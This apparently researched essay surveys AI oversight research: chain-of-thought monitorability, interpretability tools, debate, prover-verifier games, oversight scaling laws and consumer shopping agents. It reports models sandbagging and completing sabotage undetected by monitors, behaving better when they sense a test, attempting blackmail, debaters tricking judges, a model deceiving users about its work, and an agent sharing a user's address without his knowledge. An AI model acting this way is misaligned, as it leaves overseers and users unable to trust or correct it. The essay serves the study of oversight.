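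A less drastic design, the looped transformer, passes activations through some of its layers several times before choosing a word. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more reasoning steps without writing them down. Press reports have attributed this design to GPT-6 Astra, and the news site Forkast treats the claim as fact. Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

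### The measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, OpenAI's longer safety document, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports lower scores across most lengths of output. The decline therefore isn't just a result of Astra writing less. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks with no chain of thought at all.

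OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can deliberately shape its written reasoning. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Controllability would make deliberate concealment much easier, though a model that has it may not use it to mislead anyone. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes completed assigned acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

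OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is evidence of better behaviour if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if any of them depend on incriminating text, a model that writes less of it will get fewer flags for the same conduct. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

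Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible. After adjusting for the length of the text, it controls its reasoning no better than an earlier Gemini did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning slightly better than an earlier model did. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models. These results are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the architecture, since otherwise nobody outside the company can tell whether the reasoning still depends on the text.

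### Turning activations into text

If models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, following that reasoning will require studying their activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe activations in ordinary language. The method, which Anthropic published in May, uses two language models. The first receives the activations from one point in the calculation and writes a description of them. The second sees only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have conveyed.

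The score is based on the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The researchers divide the average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means the description was no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect rebuilding. Both models begin as copies of the model under study. Anthropic first trains them on summaries of text written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activations accurately, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

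A description can score well without being readable or true. In early experiments without the training on summaries, the text sometimes became nonsense even as the score improved. The two models could in theory also develop a private code that looked like English, much as "a lack answer" had a meaning for Gemma and Gemini that no person would guess. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

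The descriptions have helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and sometimes before the question gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

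In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot. A description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model wrote a line that fitted the new plan, such as one ending in "a ferocious mouse". This shows that the descriptions can identify something the model uses, though the method is unreliable.

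### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In one test, Claude plays an assistant that learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In one transcript, it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

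To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random words from each of many responses and obtained descriptions of the activations at those words. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions included a statement that the model was in a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the same criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests.

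No one can check these results directly, because there is no independent record of what the model took its situation to be. The researchers instead checked how the measure responded to changes that should make a test seem more or less likely. When they rewrote artificial questions to sound like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. It also rose and fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. The measure is therefore good for comparing one test with another, but a result of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than reading the written reasoning did, because it samples only 50 words from a response that runs to thousands.

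The method's main weakness is that its descriptions include invented details. When a passage is about the records of a Korean dynasty, for example, a description might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are right more often than isolated ones. Longer training did not reduce the number of false claims. The researchers could measure these errors only for claims about the input text, because those can be checked against the text itself. They have no such check for claims about what the model was planning or what it suspected.

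The model that writes the descriptions is also a black box, and it may infer things that the activations do not contain. It may also be unable to put some of the information in the activations into words. Each description takes about 500 tokens and covers the activations at a single point, so Anthropic finds it impractical to describe every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means, as they did when looking for the faulty Russian data.

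### The Jacobian lens

In July, Anthropic published a method that needs less computation and leaves less room for invention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The method calculates how a small change to the activations in one layer affects what the model will say, both immediately and later in the text, and averages this effect over many positions in a thousand texts. If a change in some direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", that direction is the lens's vector for "spider".

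The table for layer *l* is the average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(*l*), where *h*(*l*) is the activations in that layer and *h*(final) is those in the last layer, at the same word or any later one. Multiplying new activations by this table and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Ranking these scores gives a list of words that the model is, on average, ready to output. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention spiders from the effect of one particular sentence.

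At any moment, only about 25 of these vectors are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that combinations of so few vectors can form the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space holds meaningful content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the vectors start to represent the next word instead.

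The lens can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the text. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the words near the top of the lens's list included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. To test whether the model uses these internal words, they swapped one word's vector for another's. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of 50 problems of this kind.

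Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its "Spanish" vector with "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked, and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active vectors at every word, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify text and answer simple questions of fact, but it lost most of its ability to solve problems that needed an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, as one would expect if written reasoning serves the same function as the J-space.

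Researchers have also used the lens to find signs that a model recognises a test. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a similar scenario, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The original result had therefore made it look safer than it was. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on suspecting a test.

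### How much a model can put into words

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they differ from one input to another, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers split the activity associated with a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% or 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

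People could in principle describe much more of a model's internal states than the 10% that the model is poised to report. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up in pieces or not at all. Much of what lies outside the J-space is routine information, such as grammatical details or the number of characters in a line, which the model uses to place line breaks. People have words for these things even when the model isn't poised to report them. Descriptions from Natural Language Autoencoders, which run to hundreds of tokens, recover between 60% and 80% of the variance, although this figure and the 10% come from different calculations and are not strictly comparable.

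*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, gives a reason not to rely on models' accounts of their own internal processes. Dehaene and Naccache note that people can observe only some of their mental processes, chiefly slow step-by-step ones, and often invent accounts of the others. They see signs of the same limit in language models. In earlier work at Anthropic, a model added two numbers and then described a method that had little to do with the one it had used. A model can give such a false account without lying, because it may have no access to the process it is describing.

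Gurnee and colleagues do not think monitoring the J-space would be enough to ensure safety. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the fluent Spanish did. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. At some points, nobody can make sense of the words at the top of the list. The researchers don't know whether these are noise, concepts that no single token can name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise.

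### Concepts without a human counterpart

Some of that activity might represent distinctions that no human concept adequately expresses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign". In the paper, M stands for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the ones among them that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Xeno-representations are the distinctions in M but not in H. H lies entirely inside M here, whereas in the chess study it also included human knowledge that the machine lacked. A concept that is merely new to people, such as the ones that grandmasters partly learned from AlphaZero, would not be a xeno-representation if people could come to grasp it.

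To show that there is room for such concepts, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions:

1. At any point in its calculation, a network is in some internal state, which is a list of numbers. If those numbers can have unlimited precision, there are infinitely many possible states.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so every set of states corresponds to a property.
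3. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code. There are infinitely many descriptions, but one could arrange them all in a numbered list.
4. No numbered list can include every set of states, so some properties have no description.

The last step relies on a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose someone claims that a numbered list describes every property. We can match each number with a different state and define a new property that the first state has exactly when the first property on the list excludes it, the second state has exactly when the second property excludes it, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so the list is incomplete.

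Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and the argument no longer shows that any property is indescribable. A network with *N* states has 2^*N* properties, and one can describe any of them by listing the states that have it. A network with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties, but 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, are enough to specify any property and would fit on a page. With 300 switches, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write out such a list. Pierucci and colleagues accept that for real networks the gap is one of complexity, meaning that some properties have no description short enough to be useful.

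That leaves an argument much like Yampolskiy's about data compression, with the same weakness. Nearly all of the properties being counted are arbitrary sets of states that the network never uses. The same reasoning would apply to the states of a pendulum, and nobody thinks a pendulum has alien concepts. The distinctions that a trained network does use have a finite description, since its weights and the program that runs them specify everything it computes. That description may be far too long for anyone to follow, but the counting argument can't show that it has no short, intelligible equivalent. The argument establishes that xeno-representations are possible but provides no evidence that any exist. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether models contain them is a question for experiments.

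### How to look for such concepts

Experiments have so far found mostly familiar concepts, such as refusal, sentiment and place names. Pierucci and colleagues think this may reflect how researchers search. Most methods begin with a human concept and look for activity that matches it, and researchers often judge even the more open-ended methods by whether people can label the results. The Jacobian lens and Natural Language Autoencoders are also biased toward familiar concepts, because they always produce words. If a model had a concept without a human counterpart, a Natural Language Autoencoder would probably describe it as the nearest familiar concept.

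Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model instead, and finding out what a structure does before asking what it means. Researchers would first look for a pattern of activity that recurs reliably across many inputs. They would then strengthen or remove it and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. They would confirm any effect on data they had not used to find it, since a search through thousands of patterns will always turn up some striking coincidences. They would try to name the pattern only after these tests. A strong candidate would keep behaving the same way while every label they tried fitted it badly.

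A hypothetical pattern in a model's internal states responds to a false promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that alters the result of a computer program. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all four. But the pattern might respond to only some broken expectations, based on a distinction that nobody could put into words but that consistently affected what the model did next.

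These tests could show that a representation is real, that the model uses it and that present-day researchers don't understand it, but not that people never could. A useful further test would be to show people many examples and see whether they could learn to predict when the representation would appear. If they succeeded, they would have acquired the concept, even if they had no word for it. If nobody could, engineers could still use the representation as a warning sign. For example, if it regularly appeared before a model deleted files without permission, they could set an alarm for it.

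### Whether capable systems converge on the same concepts

Several hypotheses suggest that AI systems will have few alien concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has championed, holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. For instance, almost everything about the air in a bottle that affects people nearby depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any capable mind that has to predict the world with limited memory would have reason to discover those quantities. If most useful concepts are like that, people and AI systems should share many of them.

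Pierucci and colleagues summarise a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as neural networks become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they have different aims and learn from different kinds of data, such as text or images. Researchers test this by giving two models matching inputs and checking whether the inputs that one model represents as similar are also similar in the other. A further hypothesis is that the features that separately trained networks share are also the most likely to match activity in human brains.

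Newer evidence supports a weaker form of convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-examined the comparisons, correcting for the effect of model size on similarity scores. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement was then much weaker, but the models still matched on which things are close neighbours. Two such models are like maps that both show Lisbon near Sintra and Kyoto near Osaka but place Portugal differently in relation to Japan. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

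Agreement between models does not guarantee that people can understand the concepts they share, since two networks could converge on the same alien distinction. Much of the agreement may also come from human writing, from which most language models learn, and it could weaken in systems that learn mainly from simulations or experiments. If convergence is mostly local, people have reason to expect familiar groupings within a subject, and could approach an unfamiliar concept through its neighbours. They have less reason to expect a model to relate distant subjects as they do. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for concepts that people lack between such subjects, for example between music and law or between a proof and a program.

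## AI systems as interpreters and representatives for people

Few people will ever examine a model's activations, and researchers who examine them already use other AI systems to describe them in words. Several proposals would extend this kind of help to everyone. AI systems that people have better grounds to trust could explain the most capable AI's work, check that work, or negotiate with the AI on people's behalf, so people would not have to deal with it directly.

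Suppose a highly capable system recommends an unusual treatment to a woman with cancer. An interpreter explains the recommendation in terms she can follow. A checker looks for mistakes in it, whether or not she could understand them. A representative acts for her, for instance by arguing with her insurer's system over who pays. A bad interpreter leaves her with a false understanding of the recommendation, a bad checker misses a dangerous dose, and a bad representative accepts poor terms or secretly works for somebody else. One program could fill all three roles, but doing well in one is little evidence that it would do well in another.

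A capable AI system could act as its own interpreter, as in the tutoring conversations that Kim and colleagues propose, but then a person using it depends on the system she is trying to assess. A separate interpreter avoids that problem, though she still can't recognise a fluent mistranslation by herself. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model finish by writing a report, like the minutes of a meeting, which other people can examine. She could also ask two interpreters the same question and compare their answers.

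### Debate before a weaker judge

Methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge work they could not judge unaided go by the name of scalable oversight. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018:

1. Two equally capable systems receive a question, and each defends a different answer.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack what the other said in earlier rounds.
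3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner.
4. During training, the winner receives a reward, so both systems get better at whatever convinces the judge.

When two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, the hope is that the honest one wins, because a lie is hard to defend against an opponent that able. For example, one system might call a cancer drug safe for a patient and cite forty trials. The other could point out that she has weak kidneys, and that the only trial to include such patients stopped early because of side effects. Her doctor then has to check one trial rather than forty.

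Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in its opponent's argument. When an argument is very long, a debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails, and the judge can't tell that debater from one with no case. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A 2025 variant called prover–estimator debate is meant to reduce the problem, but support for it is so far mainly theoretical.

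### What happened when people judged debates

The early experiments used difficult questions about long stories that the judges could not read. In 2022, short debates did not help the judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could quote from the story, and judges got 84% of the answers right, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who often defended the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. People who read the debates answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people without that help.

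In both successful experiments, the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, so some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passage. The advantage shrank when judges could see the passage too, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). This matters for superintelligence because people could read everything it had read and still be unable to match its reasoning.

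A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used no hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about ten unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser, which had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned it.

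| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected more people than it misled, and the improvement is statistically significant. But the figures in the first row match 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after, and guessing between the two options would get about 46. The debate group also started well below the adviser group, and the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. So debate seems to help, but people are still poor judges after reading one. Confidence was some guide to who was right. Among answers given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, though these made up only 28% of the total. Discussing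 the question with other judges after the debate did not help.

When weaker AI models judged the same debates, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique did about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

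Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of arguing against each other. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Across these results, judges do best when someone narrows the dispute to a point they can check for themselves.

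Training systems to win debates also rewards them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to trick the judge. But they also cite the first evidence that debate training can reduce cheating on the score compared with a standard method.

### Training a strong system to write checkable answers

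Prover–verifier games train a strong system to write answers that a weaker one can check. A formal proof is the ideal case, because a small program can check it and persuasive wording can't affect the result, but most reasoning isn't formal. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this training method on school mathematics problems written in ordinary language.

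They first trained a model only to get right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The researchers then trained two models in alternating rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
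2. A large model, the prover, receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and start again.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People in a hurry also got better at judging those solutions, although no person took part in the training. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though the researchers say this part of the study had design flaws.

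Training the helpful prover to give checkable answers made it much better at mathematics, but not as good as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding it by splitting the work between two models. One finds the best answer it can, and the other, called a translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a checker can verify, without changing the answer.

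The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, training failed to make the verifier more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems. A more basic limit is that the training used problems with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the questions people would most want a superintelligence to settle.

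### How oversight fares as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the overseer gets weaker relative to the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. The first was a debate, and in the second, villagers had to identify a hidden killer through conversation. In the third, the overseer had to spot malicious behaviour that another model had planted in a program. The fourth simulated an escape from an AI company.

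The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess uses. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating from a public site where people compare chatbots. These general ratings let the researchers estimate how a gap in general ability affects success at each game.

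When a system was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, the overseer's estimated success rate was 13.5% for finding the killer, 10.0% for finding the malicious code and 9.4% in the escape game. The rate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge who guesses would get 50%. The rates fell further as the gap widened. These figures are extrapolations from simple games between models playing roles, so the exact values matter less than the differences between games, which show that an overseer's chances depend on the task as well as the gap. More capable models were better at judging debates but not at winning them, whereas in the code game greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

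### Chains of overseers

If the most capable AI system is too far beyond people for them to check it directly, they might check a system they can nearly match, have that system check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the most capable. The four estimates above already assume the best number of these steps for each game.

A chain of overseers works only if every link holds. If each overseer is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a chain of two is right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), a chain of five about 77%, and a chain of ten about 60%. For a chain of five to be right 95% of the time, each overseer would have to be right about 99% of the time. Each new generation of AI also needs checking. If a chain with a 77% chance of success had to succeed for three generations in a row, the chance would be about 46%. Engels and colleagues find that when a game favours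 the system under oversight, a single step is best.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this calculation. Systems trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, and a developer may use one system to produce training data for the next. Shared mistakes can improve the odds for a simple chain. If all five overseers go wrong on exactly the same 5% of cases, the chain is right 95% of the time. But shared mistakes do harm when people rely on one system to catch what another missed. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only one in 400, but if they have the same blind spots, they will both miss one in 20 and their agreement will look like confirmation.

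Carro and colleagues found signs of this when panels of seven AI judges discussed debates. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models from different companies. On panels made up of copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Copies in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Mixing suppliers is therefore worthwhile, but models from different companies still learn from many of the same books and websites, so their judgments are probably less independent than the number of companies suggests.

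The 95% is also hard to establish. People can measure it for the lowest links with questions they can answer, but further up they would have to take the figure from the systems below.

### Agents that act for one person

In the third role, AI systems already have real authority, though mostly over small matters. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026 and opened in December to subscribers paying $20 a month, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Meta's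 competing agent, Muse, can order groceries or call customer service for its user (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*).

Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*. Meta's AI, Muse, nonetheless became the top free iPhone app in the United States soon after its launch. Within days, a user named Matt Robb posted screenshots in which Muse had negotiated and agreed a price for an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, without him realising anyone was coming. Sood notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given it.

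A competent agent can also serve its maker's interests alongside its user's. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That gives Meta a reason to prefer an agent that buys a new television over one that advises its user to keep the old one. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions that show Muse mapping users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and sharing anonymised insights across its system. A monthly fee doesn't create the same incentive to encourage spending, but it doesn't ensure that an agent acts in its user's interest.

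*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes AI agents that act only in the interests of their users. They could run on the user's own device or in a private cloud, defend the user against surveillance by platforms, and make it easier to leave a platform. Solicitors and estate agents already have a similar legal duty of loyalty to their clients, and may not, for example, take a secret commission from the other side. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI systems should meet a comparable standard. A duty of loyalty would not settle what an agent should do when its user wants something that harms others, since human agents must also obey the law.

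### What a person has to understand to be in charge

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding something and exercising control over it. Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of how much understanding an ordinary client needs. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week without coming back for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees honoured by exchanging real goods.

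The researchers secretly ran other versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People's bargaining instructions to their agents made no detectable difference, even when they asked for hard negotiation.

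Clients can evidently use an agent like this without understanding bargaining, but they need to know what they want and tell the agent enough about what they already have. One agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. Clients also need to know how much authority they have handed over, which Robb seems not to have known. It is easier to list what the agent may never do without asking, such as giving out an address, than to foresee everything it might try.

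Knowing when to dismiss an agent is harder. The people with Haiku had no reason to complain, because they never saw the price Opus would have got. A client in the same position would need an outside comparison, such as records of similar sales or a second agent that occasionally bids for the same job. She would also need to know when the agent has changed. OpenAI now routes different tasks for Dots to different underlying models, some cheaper to run, so she can't tell from the product's name which model is acting for her.

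She can't rely on the agent's own account of its work for any of this. OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A log kept by the bank or the shop would be better evidence. She also has to be able to dismiss the agent in practice, which means she can cancel its passwords, find out what it has promised in her name and take her records to a replacement. After ten years of letting one agent run her affairs, she might know too little about them to brief another.

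### Whether a go-between only moves the problem

Someone who doesn't trust a superintelligence may see little point in trusting a second AI system to vouch for it. If the second system is deceptive or wrong, she is no better off, and she may be worse off because she has stopped checking for herself. Kim and colleagues' conversational tutor has the same weakness, and they want to develop it now, while most models still cooperate.

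The reply is that moving trust to a weaker system is worthwhile if trust in that system is easier to justify. People can test a weaker system on thousands of problems whose answers they know. It may have been in use for years, and researchers have had time to study its failures. It is also less able to plan and sustain a deception. Most people already trust institutions this way. A shareholder who can't assess a bank's accounts relies on an auditor, whom she can trust for different reasons than she trusts the bank.

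This reply is strongest for checking, where people can make the capable system show its work and a mistake is often obvious once someone points it out. It is weaker for representation, because a well-tested agent can be loyal and still lose to a better negotiator, as Haiku did, and its client may not notice.

A test record also covers only the kinds of problem in the tests, and a more capable system may produce other kinds, either by accident or because it is looking for a weakness. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new provers solely to fool them. Some verifiers resisted throughout the test, but smaller ones were fooled before it ended. A checker's record is therefore most useful when it includes attacks by systems about as capable as the one the checker will face. Testers must be able to tell when an attack has succeeded, which again requires questions with known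 answers.

People also can't keep the same trusted go-between indefinitely. As the most capable systems improve, an old go-between eventually becomes too weak to follow and check their work, and its owners have to replace it with a stronger one that has a shorter record. If capabilities advance slowly, each replacement can have years of testing before anyone depends on it. If they advance quickly, people will have to choose between a go-between they know well that can no longer keep up and a new one they have hardly tested.

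## Connecting brains to AI systems

People who rely on go-betweens have to keep replacing them as AI improves. Some technologists want to connect people to AI more directly through a brain–computer interface, a device that reads from or writes to the nervous system and links it to a computer. They argue that a close enough link would let people keep up with AI by becoming part of the same system. Implants already let some paralysed people speak, type or move a cursor, but these results support only a small part of that argument.

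### From symbiosis to "the merge"

The idea of connecting brains to computers predates the devices for doing it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where, for example, a fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it and the insect's larvae need the fig for food. Licklider had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, converting figures or plotting graphs. He wanted a computer to do that while he worked on the problem, with no surgery involved, and ordinary screens and keyboards have since made this possible. He also expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually. He thought the partnership before then might last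 15 years, though it could be "10 or 500", and that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

Vinge's 1993 paper for NASA, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated closer links between people and computers as a possible route to greater-than-human intelligence. He thought that reading even 100 bits per second directly from the brain would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require placing a huge number of electrodes very precisely. He had hoped this route would prove safer than building AI on its own, but he could not conclude that it was.

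Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He has described its long-term goal as "human/AI symbiosis", which he called "species-level important", according to BBC Science Focus' *Your brain may not be private for much longer*. His reasoning, according to R&D World, is that people need a high-bandwidth link to keep pace with AI.

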